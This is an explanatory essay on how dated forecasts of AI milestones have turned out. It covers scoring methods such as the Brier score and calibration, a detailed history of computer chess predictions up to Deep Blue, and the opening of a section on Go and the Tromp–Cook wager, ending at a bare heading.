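# How public forecasts of AI milestones have turned out, from computer chess to Olympiad mathematics and the 2029 Turing test wager

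## How a dated prediction about AI is scored

AI forecasting, the practice of predicting what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do and when, is about as old as the field itself. Since the 1950s researchers, company founders and, more recently, specialist forecasters have predicted when machines would play chess, drive cars or prove theorems. Many of those dates have passed, so anyone can now compare the forecasts with what happened, but few people do. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) describes pronouncements about the future as "usually just cheap talk, rarely revisited", and people tend to remember only the few that came true. A fair record has to include the misses and judge all the forecasts by the same rules.

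### What makes a prediction scorable

A scorable prediction names a milestone, an achievement by an AI system that an observer can judge as reached or not on a given date. It gives a date or a probability for reaching it. It also needs resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether the prediction came true, and a judge to apply them.

Much public forecasting includes almost no probabilities, firm deadlines or criteria for judging the outcome. In December 2024 The National Law Review published 65 expert predictions about AI and law for the coming year. The Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* split them into 141 separate claims and checked each one against events. The experts had given no probabilities, firm deadlines or criteria, and many of the claims were so vague that they could hardly fail.

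Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the full breadth of human thought, are the hardest to score, because no evidence can settle them while the parties disagree about whether AGI has already happened. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said "It's soon" and put AGI two to three years off, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His definition is demanding. In remarks from January 2026, reproduced in Marcus (2026), *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, it covers every human cognitive ability, up to inventing a new theory of physics. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI use the term differently and have said that AGI is already here, a claim that Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, called premature in September, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities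 must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

Legg's own forecast comes much closer to being scorable. He gives a 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, a system meets his test if it passes a broad suite of such tasks and teams of people with full access to its workings then search for months without finding a weak point. Somebody would still have to choose the tasks and appoint the teams. "By 2028" is also ambiguous, since it may or may not include 2028 itself.

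The verdict on a prediction can depend on its scope as easily as on its definitions. deBoer's *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, from February 2026, summarises a forecast by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. deBoer added that no serious person believed AI was producing even a majority of code. This referred to all code everywhere, and a count within one AI laboratory could give a quite different result. The forecast as deBoer worded it does not specify which count to use.

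Some forecasts also depend on a condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without any AI. If governments or companies impose such a slowdown, the forecast counts as neither right nor wrong.

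### Dates, ranges and probabilities

A single date is the most common form of forecast and the least informative. Someone who says "2035" may mean 2035 give or take a year, or may mean the middle of a very wide range. A median removes some of this ambiguity, because it is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. Adding a 10–90% range removes most of the rest. For example, a forecaster who gives a median of 2035 and a range of 2029 to 2060 sees a 10% chance that the milestone comes before 2029 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2060. Under this forecast, arrival in 2045 would be ten years later than the median but not very surprising.

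Forecast ranges for AI milestones usually extend further after the median year than before it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Quoting only 2034 would omit most of that information. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, objects to quoting only the median when reporting results from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs. In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 answers, the median year for machines being able to do all human work was 2073. Adamczewski recommends leaving that year out of the summary and instead giving a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

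A forecaster can also fix the year and state only a probability. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, for such a probability. The question concerns the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, a bet on whether a computer will pass for human in typed conversation by 2029. In October 2025 the pooled answer was 85%. That forecast will be easy to score once 2030 comes, but it doesn't show which year is most likely.

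The form of the question affects the answer. In the 2023 ESPAI, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), half the respondents estimated the probability of a milestone by fixed years, and the other half estimated the years at which it would reach fixed probabilities. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, and those given fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, and the survey's median date depends partly on that decision.

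A forecast's horizon is the time from when it is made to the date it names. A milestone counts as on time if it arrives within one fifth of that horizon on either side of the stated or median date, and otherwise as early or late. Suppose someone writes on 1 January 2027 that by 1 January 2037 a robot will cook a three-course dinner in a kitchen it has never seen. The horizon is ten years and a fifth of it is two, so the robot is on time if it manages the dinner between the start of 2035 and the start of 2039. A dinner in 2033 would be early, and one in 2041 would be late. The margin grows with the horizon because a two-year error matters much more in a three-year forecast than in a forty-year one. The one-fifth fraction is a convention, and a different one would change some borderline verdicts. A dinner in 2033 would immediately show that the forecast was too slow, but nobody could call it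 too fast before 2039. This lag can distort a tally of forecasts, a distortion we can call "unresolved-question bias".

### The Brier score and calibration

Probabilities need a different measure. The crudest approach is to ignore them and count hits, as the State of AI Report does. Each annual edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is a score of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Half credit can change the score a great deal. For the ten forecasts made in 2025, the report recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which is 20% without half credit and 45% with it. A hit also counts the same whether the event was nearly certain or a long shot.

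Weather forecasters ran into this problem much earlier. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give a forecaster no reason to state anything except an honest belief. In the version now in common use, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, an event has the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average squared difference between those values and the stated probabilities:

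Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ the probability given on question i, and oᵢ the outcome. Lower is better: 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own formula added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so on yes-or-no questions its scores are twice as large.)

An invented example with three questions shows the score at work. Each cell gives the stated probability and then the squared error.

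| Will it happen by the end of the year? | Outcome | Confident forecaster | Cautious forecaster | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes a named medical exam | Yes (1) | 95%: 0.0025 | 70%: 0.09 | 50%: 0.25 |
| An AI system beats the champion at a named card game | Yes (1) | 95%: 0.0025 | 70%: 0.09 | 50%: 0.25 |
| A cooking robot goes on sale for under $5,000 | No (0) | 90%: 0.81 | 60%: 0.36 | 50%: 0.25 |
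| **Brier score** | | **0.27** | **0.18** | **0.25** |

The confident and cautious forecasters leaned the same way on all three questions and were right about the same two. But one bad miss left the confident forecaster with a worse score than someone who claimed to know nothing. If the robot had gone on sale, the confident forecaster would have been far ahead with a score of 0.005, compared with 0.11 for the cautious forecaster and 0.25 for the one who claimed to know nothing. Three questions are far too few to tell skill from luck.

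Exaggerating makes a forecaster's score worse (higher) on average. Someone who correctly believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Saying 100% raises the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% raises it to 0.25. Brier wrote that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". In general, if the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper", and J. Frank Yates notes that they think such rules discourage hedging.

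The second term in that expression, q(1 − q), does not depend on the forecaster's skill. It is largest for events with even odds and shrinks towards zero for near certainties, so a person who answers easy questions can get a good score with little skill. For this reason NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warns against comparing Brier scores across different samples. A comparison between AI researchers and professional forecasters, for instance, is fair only if both groups answered the same questions.

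Calibration, a separate quality, is how well stated probabilities match frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier checked this on 85 rain forecasts by sorting them into bands. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time; when the forecaster had put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. The forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones but gave high probabilities far too often. Conversely, where it rains three days in ten, someone who forecasts 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Calibration can't be measured for someone who has made only four dated predictions about AI.

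### Four meanings of "arrived"

Even when the numbers are clear, two honest judges can disagree about whether a milestone has been reached, because "reached" can mean four things. The capability may be feasible, meaning somebody could build it; demonstrated, meaning a laboratory has shown a working system doing the task in front of witnesses; available, meaning the public can buy or use it; or widely used, meaning a large share of the people who might use it do. Years or decades can separate the first stage from the last.

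The cooking robot, forecast in 2027 for 2037, might become feasible in 2033, cook its first dinner in a laboratory in 2034, go on sale in 2036 and reach half of all restaurants in 2045. By the one-fifth rule, it would be early as a feasible technology and a laboratory demonstration, on time as a product, and late as a common appliance. Because the forecaster said only that a robot "will cook" the dinner, without specifying which milestone counted, admirers could quote the sentence as a success and critics could quote it as a failure.

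Some real forecasts also depend on widespread use, not just technical feasibility. One of the first public wagers that Baer and colleagues printed in 2002 was on whether airline passengers would "routinely fly in pilotless planes by 2030". Craig Mundie of Microsoft said yes and Eric Schmidt of Google said no, though both accepted that aircraft could already take off, cruise and land automatically. They disagreed about safety in emergencies, regulators and passengers' fears. Mundie was already largely right about feasibility when the bet was made, but because the prediction says "routinely", he can win the money only if pilotless passenger flights become widespread.

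Surveys of experts mostly ask when a task will become feasible. Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. For the broadest milestones they added "Think feasibility, not adoption". This keeps regulation and market demand out of the answer, but nobody can observe feasibility directly. Cotra (2026), in *Hurtling through 2026*, had this problem when scoring a forecast that AI had about an 80% chance of organising a child's birthday party by the end of the year, from invitations to cake. In August, Cotra felt that "every component is there", but no documented case had turned up. Two AI models that helped with the scoring gave opposite answers on whether an unrecorded case was likely, and Cotra marked the forecast "unclear".

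Forecasters also predict the delay between AI being able to do a job and being used to do it. Legg told an audience in 2024 that AGI might come soon but that deploying it was "decades away", partly because of cost, according to AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). Astral Codex Ten gives even odds that this "diffusion gap" will last less than ten years, measured from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them.

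### Where the forecasts come from

Many of the best-known forecasts come from individuals who name a date in an interview or essay, as Hassabis and Cotra did. Expert surveys such as ESPAI combine the answers of hundreds or thousands of specialists to the same questions. Forecasting tournaments score many people on the same questions, which allows organisers to rank them. Superforecasters are people whom organisers selected for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on politics and economics.

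In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs, and the price gives a rough probability of that event. In October 2026, Mint's *What will Kevin Warsh do if America's economy breaks?* described a contract on the Polymarket exchange that would return around 30% if none of about a dozen dramatic events happened that year. A buyer therefore paid roughly 77 cents for a possible dollar, which implies about a 77% chance of an uneventful year, before adjusting for risk and the wait for payment.

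The main public register of long-term wagers is Long Bets, which Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly launched in 2002. Each bet must run for at least two years, concern something of social or scientific importance, and have a stake of at least $200 from each side. The stakes go to charity. Both bettors publish their reasons under their own names. If they disagree about who won, or one of them has died, the Long Now Foundation, which runs the register, decides. The first bet on the register is the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, with $20,000 at stake (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

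Long Bets always uses even odds and allows no partial wins, which forces clear terms but hides how sure each side is. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, points out that someone who thinks an event 60% likely cannot bet against someone who thinks it certain, because at even odds both want the same side. When two people do bet, each reveals only that they think their own side is more likely than not to win. Long Bets therefore records who won, but not the probabilities needed to calculate a Brier score.

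## Chess: from a ten-year promise in 1958 to Deep Blue in 1997

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave a banquet talk to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with his colleague Allen Newell, and a journal published it early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). *Heuristic Problem Solving* made four predictions, all with a ten-year deadline. The first was that a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". The others were that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, that a computer would write music in which critics found "considerable aesthetic value", and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

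Simon had little evidence for his forecast and acknowledged that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few", according to extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020). He could point to one that found proofs in logic, one that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that played a fair game of checkers, and several with "the rudiments of chess". In a recollection on Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, a strong player who had read about Simon and Newell's own chess program remembers laughing at the forecast "because I knew too much about chess".

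The deadline for the chess prediction was November 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997, almost three decades after that deadline. The proviso about the rules does not make the forecast correct. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) gave machines no titles, but no program in 1967 could have won one anyway.

The theorem was late too. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, and AI proofs of more famous problems came only in the 2020s. The music prediction is hard to score because it names no critics. Simon already had a candidate in 1957, a computer at the University of Illinois. A "competent judge" had told him its compositions were aesthetically interesting. The psychology prediction failed, although many psychologists did adopt the language of information processing. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein,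 psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the talk.

Simon continued to defend his predictions. When the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask for the reference in 1998, Simon replied that he regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, he admitted elsewhere that he was off by a factor of four, which is a large error for a forecast whose main content was a date. He was right that a machine would eventually beat the best human players, which many chess players denied when he made the forecast.

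### How much hype there was

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original sources of many early forecasts and concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate it. This weakens the claim that AI researchers always promise too much, which writers often support by citing Simon's talk.

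In his most quoted line, from 1960, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". The technical prediction was still badly wrong by 1980. In the same passage, however, he expected people to keep many jobs because they would hold a comparative advantage wherever the surroundings were rough and the work needed flexible movement, so it is unclear whether he meant a machine with general human intelligence. A more doubtful example is the remark that *Life* magazine attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT in 1970, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and the article misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

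Some researchers did make bold forecasts. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, and the statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. But these were the views of a few prominent people. In a 1961 panel discussion, John Pierce of Bell Labs responded to Minsky's offers to bet on what computers would eventually do by asking, "how long do we have to wait?" The earliest survey Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists. Of these, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

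### David Levy's wager

Pierce's question got an answer backed by a bet in August 1968. At a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh, David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and another of the field's founders, in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Levy was earning £895 a year at the time, according to *The History of Computer Chess Part 5 Levy's Bet*.

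Levy would lose the bet if any program won a match against him within the ten years. ChessBase reports that Seymour Papert of MIT and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California later joined the other side, raising the total to £1,250. By 1973 Levy felt safe enough to forecast beyond the bet. In a passage that PaperBackSwap reproduces, he wrote that he would win even with another ten years added, and that he was tempted to think no program would earn the title of International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000. He thought an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". He cited the field's lack of conceptual progress over more than twenty years.

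No program was worth a formal challenge until 1977, when Levy began a series of two-game matches. In each, he won the first game and the computer's team gave up the second. The deciding match took place in late August 1978 at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. Levy played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, which ran on a CDC Cyber 176 mainframe. He won the match 3.5 to 1.5 and so won the bet.

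Levy then made a second, five-year bet and won it in 1984 by beating the program Cray Blitz 4–0, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki. After that he offered a prize to the first team whose program could beat him. It became part of a $5,000 award from the magazine *Omni*, with $1,000 coming from Levy. In December 1989 he lost 0–4 to Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University.

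McCarthy's ten years had turned into twenty-one. Levy had won his bet, but his 1973 forecasts had mixed results. He was right about the extra ten years, by about sixteen months. He was wrong in substance about International Masters, since by the end of 1988 Deep Thought had played seven games against them, winning five and drawing two. He was also wrong about the world champion. Winning a bet that something will not happen by 1978 is little evidence of whether it will happen by 1998. Levy changed his mind well before 1997, and told *Omni* that a computer would become "a really outstanding and terrifyingly good world champion". Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reproduces the interview. He also thought the publicity around his bet had made people want to write the program that would beat him.

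He lost a smaller wager. In December 1974 he bet Vladimir Arlazarov, of the Soviet program Kaissa, twelve bottles of Scotch against twelve of vodka that no program would master the rook and pawn against rook ending by the end of 1975. The grandmaster Yuri Averbakh judged the bet, and Kaissa passed his test on 27 December.

### From master to world champion

"Beating people at chess" covers several milestones, and forecasters often failed to distinguish them. The Fredkin Prize, which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up in 1980, had separate awards for three levels of play. The first, $5,000, went to Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories, whose machine Belle was the first to reach master status, in 1983. The second, $10,000, required a performance rating above 2,500 over 25 consecutive games against people. The third, $100,000, was for beating the world champion.

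Chess programs won single games against masters before they reached master status themselves. A reader of Winter points out in *Chess and Computers* that Chess 4.6 beat several strong players, including Levy, at blitz in 1977. Blitz favours the computer because each side has only minutes for the whole game. In 1978 Chess 4.7 won one game against Levy at tournament speed, though it lost the match.

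Bent Larsen of Denmark became the first grandmaster to lose to a computer in a regular tournament when Deep Thought beat him in the third round of an event in California in November 1988. Deep Thought scored 6.5 points out of 8 and shared first place with the English grandmaster Tony Miles. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its builders, announced the result and claimed the second Fredkin Prize in AIList Digest (1988). Larsen was then about the 96th best player in the world, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989).

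Kasparov, the world champion, played two games against Deep Thought in New York in October 1989 and won both easily. IBM hired three members of the Deep Thought team that year to build its successor, Deep Blue, which won the first game of a six-game match against Kasparov in February 1996. The Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion* calls this the first time a reigning champion had lost a tournament game to a computer. Kasparov won the match 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, and in July Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane collected the $100,000. Deep Blue's match victory came eight and a half years after a computer first defeated a grandmaster.

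### What people expected

Chess players of the 1960s who discussed whether a machine could become champion rarely gave dates, and those who ruled it out mostly did so permanently. Winter describes a 1963 Moscow television broadcast in which three Soviet grandmasters debated the question. Vasily Smyslov compared chess to music and held that a machine could not play it better than a man. Averbakh thought that machines would be able to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years. Larsen lost to a computer after 25 years, ten years earlier than Averbakh had forecast. Also in 1963, I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg wrote that people would probably keep the championship "for centuries to come", unless somebody built a fantastically fast electronic brain, which later happened. Smyslov came to check his own games with a computer and said in 2004 that it "can outdo anyone now".

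In 1984 a panel at a computing conference still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. After Larsen lost to Deep Thought, the people closest to the machines became very confident. In February 1989 Rocks's *'Deep Thought' in chess* reported that Hans Berliner, the Carnegie Mellon professor behind a rival machine called Hitech, had predicted that a successor to Deep Thought would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. In 1990 COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* quoted Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery, whose estimate was four years.

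Kasparov took the opposite view. In a 1989 interview that Winter translates, the interviewer reminded him that two leading grandmasters had already lost to computers. Kasparov called the idea of a computer champion ridiculous and said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" By that October he sounded less certain, at least about the stakes. In Sports Illustrated's *It's Mind Over Matter, 2-0* (1989), he said that he had to take on Deep Thought "to protect the human race", and that if he lost, human chess "would become second class".

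The best group forecast comes from the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, where 43 computer scientists and strong players gave the year in which they expected a program to defeat the world champion. Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn printed the answers in a 1991 book, and a post in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993) summarises them. The median was about 2000, and the mean was 2005, excluding at least one answer of "never". Hsu predicted 1994 and Levy 2014.

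Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who later made the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, predicted in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* that a computer would beat the world chess champion in about 1998. The table compares these forecasts with Deep Blue's match win in May 1997.

| Forecaster | Made | Date given | Deep Blue's win was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | by 1967 | late, by 29 years |
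| Levy, from a trend in ratings | 1986 | 1994 | late, by 3 years |
| Berliner | early 1989 | by early 1992 | late, by 5 years |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | late, by 3 years |
| Edmonton poll, median | 1989 | about 2000 | early, by 3 years |
| Levy, personal answer | 1989 | 2014 | early, by 17 years |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | about 1998 | on time |
| Adams | 1990 | by early 1994 | late, by 3 years |

Only Kurzweil's forecast meets the one-fifth rule, which is strict over horizons this short, but five of the seven forecasts from 1986 onwards were off by about three years or less. The builders tended to predict the win too early, while the Edmonton group as a whole predicted it a little too late.

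The question at Edmonton also left unclear whether "defeat" meant a single game or a match, and readers of the 1993 post on an internet chess forum asked which. One of them guessed 1996 for a game, which was right, and 2020 for a match, which was 23 years too late. Another expected that a machine would never win a match, because once a champion had lost a game and the machines were clearly improving, no champion would agree to play one.

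### Elo ratings and the straight line

Levy appears twice in the table, and his two answers are 20 years apart. The good one came from a graph.

Chess players carry a number, the Elo rating, that rises when they do better than expected and falls when they do worse. Only differences between ratings matter. If one player is rated d points above another, the expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

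Two players with equal ratings are each expected to score half the points. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about 76%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. Because programs played in ordinary tournaments, they earned ratings on the same scale as people, and anyone could see how far they were behind the best human players.

The ratings published before Deep Thought's 1989 games against Kasparov understated his advantage. Sports Illustrated listed Deep Thought at 2,551 and Kasparov at 2,795, a gap of 244 points, which implies an expected score of 80% for Kasparov. But Deep Thought's rating came from the US Chess Federation and Kasparov's from FIDE, and Hsu had noted the year before that US ratings ran about 70 to 100 points higher. On a single scale, the gap was about 330 points and Kasparov's expected score about 87%.

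Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, puts computer chess at a rating of 800, the level of a beginner, in 1956. Belle reached 2,200, the US threshold for a master, in 1983. That is enough for a rough forecast of the kind somebody could have made in the mid-1980s:

1. Between 1956 and 1983 the best programs gained 1,400 points in 27 years, or about 52 a year.
2. Kasparov's rating in late 1988 was about 2,760 on the FIDE scale, which Hsu converted to between 2,830 and 2,860 on the US one.
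3. Belle was therefore 630 to 660 points short of the champion.
4. At 52 points a year, a program would close that gap in 12 to 13 years, in 1995 or 1996.

The projected date changes only modestly with the slope, moving to about 1998 at 42 points a year and about 1993 at 62. Levy used ratings from 1967 to 1985 and reached 1994. The line also gives a rating of roughly 2,500 in late 1988, which matches a contributor's report in AIList Digest that November that Deep Thought had "just broke 2500".

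Chess programs improved steadily because faster computers let them look further ahead. A program looks ahead by trying out moves, replies and replies to the replies. Each extra half-move of depth, called a ply, multiplies the number of positions to examine. Simon and Toshinori Munakata put the multiplier for Deep Blue at about four or five, after the program had discarded hopeless lines, in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997). A machine five times as fast could therefore see about one ply further. A contributor to the 1993 forum thread cited studies that put one ply at about 200 rating points. Ratings thus grew roughly with the logarithm of computer speed, and because speed increased by a roughly constant factor each year, ratings rose by a roughly constant number of points.

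Moravec's figures agree with this surprisingly well. He estimates that programs gained about 1,900 points between 1956 and 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore rose ten-millionfold. That is seven tenfold increases, each worth about 270 points, so each fivefold increase was worth about 190.

Luck also played a part. The top programs of the late 1970s examined about 4,000 positions a second, Deep Thought about 700,000 and the Deep Blue of 1997 about 200 million. At Moravec's average rate, the nearly 300-fold increase from Deep Thought to Deep Blue should have added about 670 rating points. Deep Blue's score in the 1997 match suggests it was only about 60 points above Kasparov, and so less than 400 above Deep Thought. A given increase in speed was adding fewer points than before, but speed was also rising faster, so the yearly gain stayed near 50 points. A forecaster in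 1985 could not have known that those two changes would cancel out.

Simon and Munakata attributed Deep Blue's improvement between the 1996 and 1997 matches to chess knowledge: a larger library of openings, better scoring of positions, and different weights for different types of position. They pointed out that its speed only doubled, which let it search a fraction of a ply deeper, yet grandmasters who watched both matches saw a different kind of player. Simon was not neutral, having argued since the 1950s that knowledge mattered more than brute force, and twelve games are too few to show how much speed and knowledge each contributed. The answer hardly matters for the forecast, because the historical trend in ratings already included what programmers had learned, and it would hold as long as they kept learning at a similar pace.

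Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, shows how expertise could mislead forecasters. At Edmonton in 1989 he predicted 2000, which was three years too late. By March 1993 he had moved his forecast to the decade from 2010 to 2020. He had spent a couple of years on how a program should decide whether a lone advanced pawn is a strength or a weakness, and had come to think that searching deeper would not solve the problem. His account of the difficulty is detailed and convincing, but he based his date on the obstacles he could see while other people were removing obstacles. Levy had made a similar mistake in 1973, when he looked for new concepts and found none, although the trend did not depend on any particular idea.

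In 1957, a few programs could follow the rules of chess, but Simon and Newell had no series of ratings to extend. They instead estimated how hard the problem was, which is much less reliable than extending a trend.

### What a chess champion was supposed to prove

The date mattered to early researchers because they expected a machine that mastered chess to be capable of much more. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess "would have penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". They reasoned that because people need planning, judgement, memory and imagination to play chess well, a machine that matched the best players would need the same faculties and could then apply them to other things. Simon followed his four predictions with a more general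 one, that the range of problems machines could handle would grow "in a visible future" until it matched the range of the human mind.

Kasparov also assumed that championship chess required something close to a general mind, but he concluded that no program would beat him. He thought a program would have to surpass human intelligence, including intuition and imagination, to beat the champion, and that none could. In the 1989 interview he said a machine would never write novels or poetry either.

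Deep Blue showed that a machine could beat the best human chess player without having broader intelligence. Simon and Munakata estimated that a grandmaster almost never considers more than 1,000 lines of play before a move. Deep Blue examined billions of positions in the same time, and its builders had given it extensive knowledge of chess alone. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who had expected Kasparov to win easily, wrote in the same 1997 article that computers were "really quite dumb" at everything else. Hsu had said that Deep Thought was just a bunch of wires. Nothing in either machine would have helped it read a newspaper or cross a road. Simon and Munakata also judged computers still far behind people in complex everyday settings.

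The mistake was to treat a task that is hard for people as a measure of general ability in machines. Chess skill is only weakly linked to general ability even in people. Feigenbaum and McCorduck noted that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and many brilliant people play mediocre chess. The link was weaker still for computers, because fast search could replace most of a human player's judgement.

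This also explains how the date could be nearly right while the inference failed. Levy's graph and the Edmonton answers concerned ratings and match results. Because a rating measures how often a player wins, by whatever means, forecasters could extend the trend without a theory of intelligence. The same method did not carry over even to the board game Go, where programs had far more moves to search and nobody knew how to make them judge positions well.

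## Go and other games: a slow consensus overtaken in 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but for decades computers were far worse at Go than at chess. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's match win, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times) that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of learning. He thought it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer.

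There were good technical reasons for pessimism. A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn, and a Go player about 200. Over four moves, there are roughly 1.5 million possible sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. The New York Times calculated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue, looking 14 moves ahead, would need a year and a half to choose one Go move, even after discarding most of the possibilities.

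Such a search would not have helped much anyway, because nobody could write a formula to score the positions at the end of it. A chess program can get a rough score by adding up the pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on. All Go stones are alike, and a single one can turn a large, safe-looking territory into a captured one. Strong players judge positions by recognising patterns that they struggle to put into words. David Fotland, who wrote the leading program The Many Faces of Go, gave it about 1,100 patterns by hand and called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go".

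### The Tromp–Cook wager

Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu, for a beginner, down to 1 kyu, and then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. A difference of one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. Professionals have their own scale of 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps between ranks.

In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist and strong amateur player, thought the answers were too optimistic and doubted that people would bet money on them. According to computer-go.info, Tromp offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted for $1,000.

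The original terms let Cook use any hardware he could carry to the playing site. In 2010 the two men also had to agree on time limits, a shorter match and whether a remote computer could play some of the games. On a Go players' forum, *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters picked Tromp and seven picked the computer. At the match in London in late December, Cook ran The Many Faces of Go on his laptop, and Tromp, by then a European 2-dan, won 4–0. The International Go Federation's *Flying Finn wins London Open* reported that Tromp declined to repeat the bet because he expected to lose within a couple of years.

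Tromp played a rematch in January 2012, over the internet and against a different program, Zen. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) gives the result as 3–1 to Zen. Tromp had therefore won the wager by little more than a year. Cook's forecast had a horizon of 13 years, so it counts as on time under the one-fifth rule, although he lost the bet. The choice of program may also have affected the wager, since Zen was probably stronger than The Many Faces of Go in 2010, but Zen's author had said it would not take part.

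### Random games as a way of judging positions

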